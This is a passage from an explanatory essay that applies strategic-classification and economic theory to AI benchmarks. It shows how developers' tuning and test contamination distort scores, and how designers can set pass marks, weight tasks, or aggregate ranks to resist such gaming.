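To define improvement, they compare people's quality after they respond to a rule with their quality before. Let Y be the true quality and f the rule. The improvement that the rule incentivises is

I(f) = E[Y after the response to f] − E[Y]

where E is the average over everyone the rule applies to. If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise it incentivises gaming. The first term is counterfactual: it is the quality these same people would have if they changed their behaviour in response to the rule. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as incentivising improvement even though some people game it.

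A benchmark score is an effect of a model's ability and not a cause of it, so raising the score directly does nothing for the ability. It might seem to follow that rewarding scores can only lead to gaming. Miller and colleagues show with a small example that this is wrong. Translated to benchmarks, let X be the breadth of a model's training, let quality be X plus random noise, and let the score be quality plus more noise. The developer can change X by an amount a and can also change the score directly, by gaming, so that it moves by b in total. The cost is

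½(1.25a² + 2k·a·b + 1.25b²)

and the designer rewards only the score. If k is −0.75, broad training makes a higher score cheaper to reach. The developer's best response raises the score by 1.25 and the quality by 0.75. If k is +0.75, the two compete, and the best response raises the score by the same 1.25 but lowers the quality by 0.75. Someone who sees only the scores can't distinguish a better model from a worse one, even though the rule and the gain are identical.

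Their main result is that anyone who could always design rules that incentivise improvement could also work out the direction of cause and effect. Suppose two variables are linked, nobody knows which causes the other, and a designer wants a rule that improves the second when people can change only the first. If such a rule exists, the first variable must cause the second, and if none exists, the second causes the first. Repeating this for each linked pair reveals every direction in the causal network. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Observational data alone generally can't settle these directions, so a designer needs other evidence, such as experiments.

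Miller and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove good incentives are impossible. Benchmark designers are also better placed than most employers, because they can copy a model, train the copy and compare the two, as Singh and colleagues did with Arena data. Such an experiment still needs a good measure of usefulness outside the test, which the designer lacked to begin with.

Some later researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that designers often lack the knowledge needed to draw a causal graph or list the improvable features. It proposes a model in which effort improves quality with some probability, so the designer needn't sort the features in advance. But if Miller and colleagues are right, any such method that succeeds still needs causal information, which here presumably comes from the assumptions about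 that probability.

### When gaming can only go so far

Kleinberg and Raghavan's party can do as much of the easiest activity as its effort budget allows. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead studies people who get one attempt at passing a threshold and can't be sure how much it will raise their score. They can game, improve or do nothing. Gaming takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score more.

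Suppose that gaming adds between 0 and 10 points to a score and improvement adds between 5 and 15, with every amount in each range equally likely. Passing is worth 1, gaming costs 0.1, and improvement costs 0.3. A developer who is 1 point short of passing does better by gaming, which works with probability 0.9 for an expected net gain of 0.8, than by improving, which is certain to work but gains 0.7. At 4 points short, improving still gains 0.7 and is the better choice, because the expected gain from gaming falls to 0.5. In this example, developers less than 2 points short will game, those between 2 and 12 points short will improve, and those further away will do neither. If improvement cost 0.7 instead, gaming would be better for everyone within 9 points and nobody would improve.

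Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that people just below the threshold always prefer to game. They also prove, under fairly restrictive assumptions about scores and costs, that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. The higher threshold reduces gaming by unqualified people and, where the cost of improving is low enough, leads more people to improve. But it also means that more of the already qualified people have to game to pass.

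This adds a case in which a designer can encourage improvement by changing the rule but not the test. It works because gaming can close only a limited distance, beyond which only real improvement is likely to be enough. The measured returns to practice suggest that format tuning is limited in the same way. The model's assumption that anyone who chooses to improve is certain to become qualified fits AI development less well, because a developer can spend a great deal on a training run that fails.

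### Fair preparation and unequal preparation

Many researchers regard training for a type of task as ordinary preparation. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) treats fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions as the normal baseline and reserves the word "cheating" for fine-tuning on the test questions. Training for a type of task makes a model better at what customers buy it for, and it would be hard to ban because almost any useful training resembles some test.

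Legitimate preparation can still spoil a comparison. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports a search of the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants built from the same model, LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on that task by 10.6%. Alpaca's data contained none, and it beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The two assistants differ in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. But if a few dozen examples can have such an effect, a test meant to show how models handle an unfamiliar task may instead show which models were trained on examples of it.

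Unequal preparation also put the weaker model ahead in the example of two models with qualities of 70 and 72. Its developer broke no rule, but had practised the test's format when the other developer had not. That ranking would still be right for a customer who cares only about answers in that format, because skill with the format is then part of the model's quality. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that what people call gaming usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. A benchmark designer therefore has to decide which ability the score should represent before calling any training gaming. The designer can also serve customers with different needs by publishing each model's score both before and after shared practice.

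## Where should a pass mark be set if developers will tune to reach it?

A designer who expects gaming should set the published pass mark above the true standard by the most points a developer would find worth gaining through gaming. This follows from Hardt and colleagues' theory of strategic classification, which covers yes-or-no decisions such as whether a public agency may buy a model or a company may release one.

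### The rule and the response

Hardt and colleagues start with a population of parties. Each party has features x, and a function h gives the truth about it: +1 if it is qualified and −1 if it isn't. For a benchmark, the party is a developer and x is its model's score before any gaming. The designer publishes a rule f that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. A party can then change its features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y), and it chooses the y that maximises

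f(y) − c(x, y)

Let Δ(x) be this choice. The designer's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x) for a party picked at random from the population. As in the school example, the true label h(x) depends on the original features, so accepting an unqualified party is a mistake even if it has changed its features to look qualified.

A rejected party that changes nothing gets −1. If it moves to some y that the rule accepts, it gets 1 − c(x, y). Moving is better when 1 − c(x, y) > −1, which means the cost is below 2, the difference between the two outcomes. A party that the rule already accepts has no reason to move. The value 2 depends only on the choice of units. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, give a rejected party 0 instead of −1, so their limit is 1. They also assume that a party that breaks even moves, while Hardt and colleagues assume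 that it stays put. The examples here use payoffs of +1 and −1 and assume that a developer who breaks even tunes.

### Why one threshold is enough

The designer could choose among a vast number of rules, but the search becomes simple if the gaming cost is separable, which means that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here c₂(y) is the cost of reaching y, and c₁(x) is the amount subtracted for what a party already has. In the school example, a family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for 50 more. The maximum with 0 sets the cost of getting worse to zero.

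Now take any rule f, however complicated. A party that wants to be accepted looks for the cheapest y that the rule accepts. Let t be the lowest value of c₂ among all the accepted features. The party can afford to reach it if t − c₁(x) < 2, so the parties who end up accepted are those with

c₁(x) > t − 2

No other detail of the rule affects who passes. The designer could replace the rule with one that accepts every y with c₂(y) of at least t, and the same parties would pass, so the designer only has to choose the threshold t.

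Hardt and colleagues' algorithm finds this number from examples of parties whose original features and true status the designer knows. Suppose a designer has six models with untuned scores of 58, 64, 67, 69, 72 and 78. Careful outside testing has shown that those at 64, 72 and 78 are good enough and the others are not. Each point of gaming costs 0.2, so a developer can afford 10 points. The algorithm works as follows:

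1. It places each example on the cost scale by computing c₁(x). Here that is 0.2 times the score, so the model at 72 is at 14.4.
2. It finds the highest threshold each example could still reach by spending 2. For the model at 72 this is 16.4, or a score of 82.
3. For each of these thresholds, it counts the mistakes the designer would make after everyone has responded. It also counts the mistakes from rejecting everybody.
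4. It publishes the threshold with the fewest mistakes.

| Published pass mark | Lowest untuned score that still passes | Mistakes among the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 58 | 3 |
| 74 | 64 | 2 |
| 77 | 67 | 3 |
| 79 | 69 | 2 |
| 82 | 72 | 1 |
| 88 | 78 | 2 |
| Nobody passes | none | 3 |

The algorithm chooses 82 and makes one mistake, rejecting the good model at 64. It needs to check only seven possible marks because the number of mistakes changes only when the mark passes a model's highest reachable score.

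By Hardt and colleagues' formula, about 400,000 examples are enough to be 95% sure that the resulting rule's accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer would usually be enough. But even the large Chatbot Arena dataset described earlier covered only 243 models, and a designer would also have to find out how good each model really is and what it would have scored without gaming. Designers will more often have to decide on the true standard by judgement and then add the developers' reach to it.

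### When the cost is not separable

A simple test identifies many costs that aren't separable. If a cost is separable and staying put is free, moving from one state to another and moving back can't both cost something. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, where gaining a point costs 0.2 in mathematics and 0.1 in programming, and losing points is free but doesn't offset the cost of gains elsewhere. Going from 80 in both tasks to 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming costs 2, and so does going back, so this cost isn't separable, although it is a natural one for a finished model. The cost of changing a single score passes the test because only moving up costs anything.

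Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs. Computer scientists know no fast method that solves every case of such a problem, and most believe there is none. The result holds even if the designer knows the truth about every party in the population. In the proof, each move to a different state costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so only some moves are worth making. Hardt and colleagues arrange those moves to encode a logic puzzle, so a fast method for finding a nearly optimal rule would also solve the puzzle quickly.

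This result concerns the hardest cases and a high degree of precision, which increases with the size of the population. In practice, a designer with a few dozen models and a short list of plausible rules can try every rule. But a designer can't expect a general-purpose program to find the best rule for a benchmark with many tasks and a complicated pattern of gaming costs.

Hardt and colleagues also solve an intermediate case, in which a party can choose among k ways of gaming, each with its own separable cost, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The best rule sets a threshold for each way and requires a party to meet all k. The time needed to find this rule grows roughly as m^k, where m is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations of thresholds for two ways of gaming and 10^15 for five.

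### Publishing 80 to enforce 70

Suppose an agency wants to buy only models with a true quality of at least 70. Passing is worth 2 to a developer and each point of gaming costs 0.2, so a developer will game the test to gain up to 2/0.2 = 10 points. If the agency sets the pass mark at 70, every model between 60 and 70 will pass after some gaming, though none is good enough. If it sets the mark at 80, a model needs a true quality of at least 70 to pass.

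| True quality | If the pass mark is 70 | If the pass mark is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Developer spends 1.0 and passes | Passing would cost 3.0, so developer spends nothing and fails |
| 70 | Passes without gaming | Developer spends 2.0 and passes |
| 75 | Passes without gaming | Developer spends 1.0 and passes |
| 85 | Passes without gaming | Passes without gaming |

The higher mark gives the right result for every model, but the developer of the model at 75, which was already good enough, must now add 5 points that don't improve it. Adding them uses up half the value of passing. A developer with such a model who refuses on principle to game the test will fail, even though the model deserves to pass.

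In general, if passing is worth V and each point costs k, the designer should publish a pass mark equal to the true standard plus V/k. The mark therefore rises with the value of passing. If that value doubles to 4, the mark rises to 90. If it exceeds 6, the mark would have to be above 100, so no mark on a 100-point test can keep out all the unqualified models. On GSM8K, a real benchmark, practice on the type of task raised older models' scores by about 22 points. If every developer could afford a gain like that, the agency would have to publish a mark of 92 to enforce a standard of 70.

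In the standard theory, raising the mark can undo the damage from gaming. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) cites a proof that the best attainable accuracy is the same with gaming as without it. This applies only to the decision to pass or fail. Developers stop spending once they reach the mark, so all the models with qualities between 70 and 80 score exactly 80, and a buyer choosing among the models that passed can no longer tell these models apart.

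### What the higher mark costs good models

Milli and colleagues measure this cost with the social burden, which is the least a qualified party would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified parties. The average includes parties that would rather fail than spend that much. Suppose the models' true qualities are spread evenly between 50 and 100, so that 60% are good enough.

| Published pass mark | Share of all models that pass wrongly | Share of all models that fail wrongly | Average burden on a good model |
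|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 75 | 10% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 85 | 0% | 10% | 0.75 |

Milli and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of costs, raising the mark improves accuracy up to some point and then reduces it, while the burden never falls. Any mark that is more accurate than the naive one also puts a greater burden on qualified parties. Marks above the most accurate one are worse in both respects, so the sensible choices lie between the naive mark and the most accurate one, here from 70 to 80. A mark of 75 removes half of the mistakes with a quarter of the burden, which may be better than 80 if a few weak models do little harm. For a safety test, the designer might reasonably insist on 80.

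In this example, the higher mark improves the agency's decisions, but developers waste as much on gaming as before. At either 70 or 80, a fifth of the developers game, at an average cost of 1. Raising the mark from 70 to 80 changes which developers game, from those with inadequate models to those with adequate ones.

Milli and colleagues offer another argument for a mark between the extremes. The designer might be unable to commit to a rule and might change it after seeing the results, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own choice. If the agency publishes a mark of 70, everyone who scores exactly 70 got there by gaming, and almost none of their models are good enough, so the agency would want to reject them. At 75, the developers who tuned to the mark have models with qualities between 65 and 75, and half of these are good enough. An agency that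 considers both kinds of mistake equally bad then has no reason to change its decision. In this example, every mark from 75 to 80 is stable in this sense, and those below 80 have a lower burden than 80 does.

This assumes that every developer who would profit from gaming does it. If only half of the developers are willing or able to game, a mark of 70 wrongly passes 10% of all models, and a mark of 80 wrongly fails 10%, because honest developers with models between 70 and 80 can't get through. The two marks are then equally accurate, and if fewer than half of the developers game, the higher mark is less accurate. Milli and colleagues point out that people often need time to learn how to game a rule, as when self-published romance authors exchanged tips in private chat groups on how to exploit Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest starting near the naive threshold and raising it as the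 knowledge spreads, which seems good advice for a new benchmark too.

The burden also falls unevenly if some developers pay more for each point than others. Suppose a large company pays 0.2 per point and a small laboratory pays 0.4, so the laboratory can afford only 5 points. If the published mark is 80 and each has a model at 72, the company's model passes and the laboratory's fails. A mark of 75 would be right for the laboratory, but it would let the company get a model through at 65, so no single mark is right for both. Milli and colleagues prove that if one group's costs are κ times the other's and their qualified members are otherwise alike, the difference in burden is (κ − 1) times the burden on the group with the lower costs. With κ = 2, the difference is 0.08 at a mark of 75 and 0.33 at a mark of 80, so a stricter mark makes the inequality worse.

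Milli and colleagues find a related effect when scores are equally hard to raise for two groups, but the qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified. Their example uses 301,536 American credit scores, in which Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold for a loan widened the difference in burden between the groups. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard they were to raise, so the exercise doesn't measure how much anyone gamed them. An AI benchmark could have the same problem if a capable model scores lower because the test's format is unfamiliar.

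A designer can reduce the burden by making scores harder to game. If each extra point takes 1 unit of effort instead of 0.2, developers will add at most 2 points, and the agency can enforce a standard of 70 by publishing a pass mark of 72. The average burden on good models falls from 0.33 to 0.07, even though each point takes five times as much effort, because far fewer models need extra points and those that do need fewer. Tune-before-test might have this effect by using up the easy gains first, though the agency would then have to restate its standard in terms of scores after tuning.

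The burden can disappear if the gap between good and bad models is large enough. Suppose every inadequate model scores 65 or below and every adequate one scores 76 or above. If tuning can't lift the inadequate models to a pass mark of 76, nobody has a reason to game the test, because the adequate models already pass. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, use this link between gaps and gaming to design learning methods that look for the rule with the widest margin between the two groups. Under their assumptions, two of their three methods lead parties to manipulate only a finite number of times. However, successive AI models often differ by only a few points, so a benchmark designer can't count on such a gap.

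Researchers have also built the trade-off between accuracy and burden into the training of decision rules. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty for social burden to the quantity that training minimises. The designer still has to decide how large the penalty should be, which means judging whose losses matter more.

### How well the theory fits AI benchmarks

The theory assumes that the designer knows how much effort gaming takes, that each party responds once, that gaming leaves true quality unchanged, and that parties don't compete. Benchmark designers clearly don't know how much effort gaming takes, developers often respond more than once, and gaming often changes a model's true quality. The assumption that parties don't compete can be roughly true of a pass mark, but not of a ranking.

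When tuning also improves the model, the mark doesn't have to rise as far. Suppose each point gained by tuning brings 0.4 points of real quality, and the agency cares about the model's quality after tuning. With a published mark of 76, the weakest model that can pass starts at 66 and gains 10 points, 4 of them real, so it ends with a quality of 70, which is just enough. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a burden on qualified parties may be acceptable if the rule also leads others to improve. Haupt and colleagues' theory of benchmarks assumes, contrary to Hardt and colleagues, that a developer's effort really does improve performance and that society values the improvement.

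If an agency accepts a model as soon as one variant passes, a developer that submits many variants can pass by luck as well as by gaming the test. A model whose true score is two standard deviations of test noise below the mark has a 2% chance of passing on a single try. If its developer may submit 27 equally good variants, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. The agency should therefore limit the number of attempts or judge a developer by the average of its results.

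The designer may also revise the rule as results come in. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study a designer who faces one party after another, sees only their altered features, and learns after each decision whether it was right. A standard method takes a majority vote among all the rules that have made no mistake so far. If one of the rules is perfect and nobody games, this method soon stops making mistakes, but when parties do game, it can be wrong every time. No method without randomness can guarantee fewer mistakes than roughly the number of alternative states within a party's reach. Benchmark designers face a harder problem, because they seldom learn whether a model that passed was good enough.

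Competition matters less for a pass mark than for a leaderboard because one developer can pass without making another fail. But it can still change what passing is worth. If five developers expect to share a contract worth 2 equally, passing is worth 0.4 to each, and each will game by at most 2 points instead of 10. The right mark then depends on how many developers expect to pass. Rankings need a different theory, and *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives conditions under which competition for rank has a stable outcome.

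Developers can value passing differently even when they aren't competing. Sundaram and colleagues extend the theory to parties who value acceptance differently, including some who would rather be rejected. Their example is testing for COVID-19, which some low-paid workers without paid leave wanted to avoid because a positive result would cost them income. A developer might similarly prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities if a high score meant restrictions on the model. Sundaram and colleagues show that learning a good rule from examples remains easy with separable costs, whatever the parties prefer. However, lowering a score is usually free under separable costs, so a developer who wants a low score can stay below any threshold. A pass mark designed for developers who want high scores therefore shouldn't be reused for a test that they want to fail.

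The gaming cost is the hardest thing for a designer to know, and it may not be a fixed amount per point. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English family of language models, treats contamination as a game between developers. In its model, training on test data has a fixed cost at the start and a further cost that grows with the amount, partly because the model may become worse at other things. The developer also risks being caught. If gaming cost 0.5 at the start and 0.2 for each point, developers would find it worthwhile to add at most 7.5 points, and the agency should publish 77.5 instead of 80. At 80, it would reject adequate models between 70 and 72.5. An agency that sees only the final scores cannot directly tell which of these costs its developers face.

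## How should task scores be combined when some are cheaper to raise than others?

A designer who combines several task scores into one should usually give less weight to a task that some developers can game much more easily than others. If every developer can game a task equally easily, the ranking stays the same, and a task may deserve more weight if effort on it brings real improvement. The designer can also combine each model's ranks on the tasks instead of averaging its scores. This often forces a developer to game more tasks to reach first place, but it has side effects.

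### How a weight attracts gaming

A composite score is a weighted average of task scores. Suppose a task has weight β and a developer earns one unit of reward for each point of the composite. Let the cost of raising the task score by d points be d²/(2m), so that each further point costs more than the last, and a larger m means cheaper gaming. The developer chooses d to maximise

βd − d²/(2m)

The next point earns β and costs d/m, so the developer stops when d = mβ. Each of these points adds β to the composite, for a total rise of mβ². Halving the weight β cuts this rise to a quarter, because the developer gains half as many points by gaming and each point counts half as much.

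If every developer has the same m, all the composites rise equally and the ranking stays correct, though each developer has spent mβ²/2 without moving up. Gaming can distort the ranking when m differs between developers. Suppose developer A has m = 20 on task 1 and developer B has m = 4, while the two are equal on task 2. With a weight of ½ on task 1, gaming that task raises A's composite by 5 points and B's by 1, so A gains 4 points on B. With a weight of ¼, the rises are 1.25 and 0.25, so A gains only 1 point.

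The lower weight also hides real differences on task 1. Suppose both tasks matter equally to users and task 2 gets whatever weight task 1 loses. The table shows B's lead over A in two cases, with negative numbers where A is ahead.

| True abilities | B's true lead | Published lead if task 1 has weight ½ | Published lead if task 1 has weight ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is 6 points better on task 1, and they are equal on task 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
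| B is 12 points better on task 1, and A is 3 points better on task 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The lower weight corrects the ranking in the first case, but in the second it makes a correct ranking wrong, because B's main strength counts for too little.

Lowering the weight on one task raises the weight on another, so some of the gaming moves there. This doesn't distort the ranking here because A and B can game task 2 equally easily. If A had the same advantage on both tasks, equal weights would do the least damage. A would gain 8 points on B with equal weights and 10 with weights of ¼ and ¾. The best weights therefore depend on how much a developer's advantage in gaming varies between tasks.

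### Committing to a flatter rule

Economists have studied how strongly a decision should depend on data that people can game. In the model of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, each party has a natural score η, which it would get without gaming, and a gaming ability γ. The designer sees only the final score x and assigns each party a value Y that should be as close as possible to η. The rule and the response to it are

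Y = β₀ + βx and x = η + mβγ

This is the response derived above, with mγ in place of m. A high score can now come from a high η or a high γ, and the designer can't tell which. The same economists' *Muddled Information* gives general conditions under which stronger incentives to game make behaviour less informative. In that paper, a party's payoff depends directly on what an observer believes about it. The later paper adds a designer who chooses a rule.

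A naive designer estimates β from data collected before anyone had a reason to game, when x equals η, so the estimate is 1. After the designer publishes this rule, the parties with high γ raise their scores most, and the rule counts their gaming as quality. The designer can re-estimate β from the new data and publish the result, repeating this until the estimate matches the rule in force. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point and give 0.7 as an example. Their main result is that a designer who can commit to a rule should set β below the fixed point, perhaps at 0.6 in this example.

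A simple case reproduces these numbers. Suppose η and γ are unrelated and normally distributed, and gaming at β = 1 adds 7/8 as much variance to the scores as η does. The average squared error, as a share of the variance of η, is then

(1 − β)² + (7/8)β⁴

The table splits this error into two parts. The first remains even if the designer uses the scores as well as possible, and the second comes from using them any other way.

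| β | Error that the scores leave | Error from how the designer uses them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 47% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.7 (fixed point) | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 26% | 38% |

At the fixed point, the designer already makes the best use of the scores, so putting slightly less weight on them adds almost no error of the second kind. But it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. If the designer keeps lowering the weight, they eventually ignore too much real information and the total error rises again.

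Such a rule is hard to keep to. When β is 0.6, the parties game less, and re-estimating β from their scores gives 0.76. The rule then appears to make too little use of the scores, but if the designer raises β, the gaming returns. Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately used credit data less than its rivals would be at a disadvantage, so they expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. The same could happen to companies that choose AI models by their scores.

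Frankel and Kartik assume that the designer cares only about accuracy, not about the resources the parties use for gaming, and that gaming has no value in itself. They describe their model as deliberately stylised, so the direction of their advice should apply to benchmarks better than the numbers do.

### Publishing a score for others to use

Benchmark designers usually publish a score and leave the decisions to others. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* deals with this situation. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball extends their earlier model to several features, and parties differ in their natural level and gaming ability on each. An intermediary who wants the same thing as the decision-maker combines the features into one score. The intermediary can commit to the weights but can't control what the decision-maker does with the score.

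If a benchmark had only one task, multiplying its score by 0.6 would achieve nothing, because a buyer who knew about it could divide by 0.6. With several tasks, a buyer who sees only the composite can't undo a change in the tasks' relative weights. The designer can therefore discourage gaming by choosing the weights, even without any power over buyers. However, leaderboards often show the task scores next to the composite, and buyers can then apply their own weights. A low weight on an easily gamed task protects the ranking only to the extent that buyers and the press rely on the composite.

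Ball also compares the intermediary with a decision-maker who can commit directly. Under certain conditions, that decision-maker should respond less to every feature than they would at the fixed point. This agrees with Frankel and Kartik's result for a single feature.

### When a task should gain weight

Gaming can also make a score more informative, if the better parties can game it more easily. In the first row of the table of rankings, B was 6 points better on task 1 but lost because A could game more easily. If their abilities to game were swapped, gaming would add 4 points to B's lead at a weight of ½, and the ranking would be right. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) concludes that a designer may want to use a feature that is easy to change for the people being sought and hard for everyone else. This could apply to AI developers if the engineering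 skill that makes a good model also makes tuning easy. But a rich company with a mediocre model can also tune easily.

Björkegren and colleagues allow for many features and describe the costs of changing them with a matrix, which can also show whether changing one feature makes another easier to change. They estimated such costs in a field experiment in Kenya. Their method weights features by the inverse of the cost matrix, so features that are easy to manipulate count for less. They criticise the common practice of keeping features that seem trustworthy and dropping the rest, because it treats the cost of manipulation as infinite for the first group and zero for the second. A benchmark designer who deletes every task that developers have learned to tune for makes the same mistake.

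The advice changes more fundamentally if effort improves the model. Haupt and colleagues derive the best weights for this case. For a single task, the weight is

v = x·w / (x + r·s)

Here w is the value to society of one more point, x is how easily effort raises the score, s is the variance of the noise in the score, and r is the developer's risk aversion. If w = 1 and r·s = 5, a task with x = 20 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with x = 4 gets 0.44. The task that is easier to improve gets more weight, whereas under the theory of pure gaming, a task that is easier to game should get less.

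This is because scores are noisy. A higher weight exposes a cautious developer to more luck, which is worth accepting only if the weight also produces a lot of improvement. Without noise or aversion to risk, v would equal w however hard the improvement was. Ease of improvement therefore justifies setting a task's weight closer to its value to society, but not above it.

Haupt and colleagues estimated these quantities for thousands of test questions. With a family of small models, a 10% improvement on a question cost about $385 at the 10th percentile, $4,200 at the median and $37,000 at the 90th percentile. Any single question's rank by cost is uncertain. A HellaSwag question about dog tricks ranked 1,489th cheapest, with a confidence interval from 194th to 13,373rd. They measured noise across eight training runs of another small model that differed only in their random starting conditions.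 Even after they adjusted for difficulty, HellaSwag questions were about three times as noisy as MMLU questions, which would be a reason to give HellaSwag less weight.

The designer also has to choose w, and this choice can matter more than how hard each score is to raise. Haupt and colleagues based w on a survey of 1,500 workers about where they would like help from AI. Each of the 52 mathematics questions in their sample did worse than at least one general-knowledge question on both of the survey's criteria. Scientists or software companies would probably have given mathematics more weight.

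Effort to raise a benchmark score usually produces both gaming and real improvement. If 40% of what A and B each gain on task 1 is real improvement, A's undeserved gain at a weight of ½ falls from 4 points to 2.4.

### Counting ranks instead of points

A designer can combine the rankings that the separate tasks produce instead of averaging their scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach using the theory of elections. It treats the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, with each dataset ranking the models by their scores. It then examines how many datasets a developer must train on to put a chosen model in first place.

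The comparison covers four rules. The first two rank models by the mean or the median of their scores. The third, mean win rate, averages over the datasets the share of models that a given model matches or beats. The fourth, pairwise majority, requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

In a small example, ten models take four tasks. The leader scores 80 on each, the developer's model scores 65, and the other eight finish between them in the same order every time. Training on a task raises the developer's model to 100 on that task. Under the mean, training on two tasks is enough to match or beat the leader, because (100 + 100 + 65 + 65)/4 = 82.5. The median and pairwise majority also require two. Mean win rate requires all four, because it counts only how many rivals each model beats, so a very high score on one task can't make up for last place on another.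 After training on three tasks, the developer's model beats nine rivals on each of those and none on the fourth, for a total of 27, while the leader beats eight on each of the three and nine on the fourth, for a total of 33.

Training on a dataset has the same effect on a leaderboard as what election theorists call shift bribery, in which a briber pays some voters to move one candidate up their rankings without changing the order of the others. Gordienko and colleagues assume that each dataset has a fixed price, no matter how far the model climbs, so a developer who pays for a dataset will aim for the top of its ranking. With the quadratic cost used earlier, a developer would instead spread smaller gains over many tasks.

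Because the two problems match, results about elections carry over to benchmarks. For example, finding the set of datasets that requires the fewest resources is NP-hard under mean win rate if no models tie on a dataset. It is also NP-hard under the Borda count, which gives a model one point for every rival it beats on a dataset and produces the same ranking as mean win rate when there are no ties.

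This is much weaker protection than it sounds because, like Hardt and colleagues' result about finding the best rule, it concerns the hardest cases, whereas a developer has to rig only one benchmark. A benchmark with 24 tasks has about 17 million possible sets of tasks, and a computer can check them one by one. With 57 tasks there are too many sets to check, yet Gordienko and colleagues found the exact minimum with ordinary optimisation software. Developers who can use a few extra datasets can also make a reasonable guess instead of finding the minimum.

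### How many tasks it takes

The number of tasks a developer must train on is a better guide to a benchmark's safety. Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number for two benchmarks, treating each model in turn as the one the developer wants to promote. For MMLU, which has 57 subjects, they used 22 models tested by the evaluation suite HELM. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, they used 4,507 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The table gives the median over all models for each benchmark.

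| Aggregation rule | Subjects needed on MMLU | Tasks needed on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest rule for a typical model to rig, but the typical model on a leaderboard with 4,507 entries is far from first place. A designer should worry more about strong models that could get there by raising their scores on a few tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under the mean, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. The last two estimates are too uncertain to say which of those two rules is safer near the top. On MMLU, three models could do it under the mean and one under each of the other two rules.

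The calculation makes gaming look easier than it is in some ways, because it assumes that training on a dataset produces a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere. In practice, leaked questions may raise a score only partly and make the model worse at other tasks. The calculation also makes gaming look harder than it is by treating the 57 subjects of MMLU as if each needed separate training. Practice with lettered multiple-choice questions can raise scores in all of them at once, so counting ranks gives little protection against a developer who trains on the type of task.

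Mean win rate also depends on which other models are in the table, so a developer can raise a model's rank by entering more models. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three and ranks first. B's developer then enters two slightly weaker versions of B, which finish just behind it on every task. On the first two tasks, A now beats three models and B beats two. On the third, B beats three and A beats none. A has six wins in total and B has seven, so B takes first place although neither model's scores have changed. A designer who uses this rule should count only one model per developer when calculating win rates.

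HELM's organisers first used mean win rate because their tests had different metrics that are hard to average. In 2025 they used the mean score for a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depend on the set of models and can be affected by small changes in scores. Pairwise majority avoids the first problem because it compares two models without involving any others. But its results can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gordienko and colleagues found a clear winner on both of their benchmarks, so cycles did not affect first place there.

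### What kind of model a win rate encourages

Even if nobody games the test, the rule for combining scores affects which models developers build. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study users who can choose a different model for each task. They tend to pick the better model but make mistakes, especially when two models are close in quality. Donahue and Raghavan define a model's win rate as the chance that users pick it, and assume developers want to maximise it.

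Suppose there are two tasks and an existing model is worth 5 to users on each. A new developer can build a model worth 12 in total, divided between the tasks as it chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, users pick a model worth v over the existing one with probability 1/(1 + e^(5−v)). The last column shows weighted win rate, an alternative proposed by Donahue and Raghavan that multiplies a model's chance of being picked by its value on that task.

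| Value of the new model on each task | Average win rate | Average value users receive | Average weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 |

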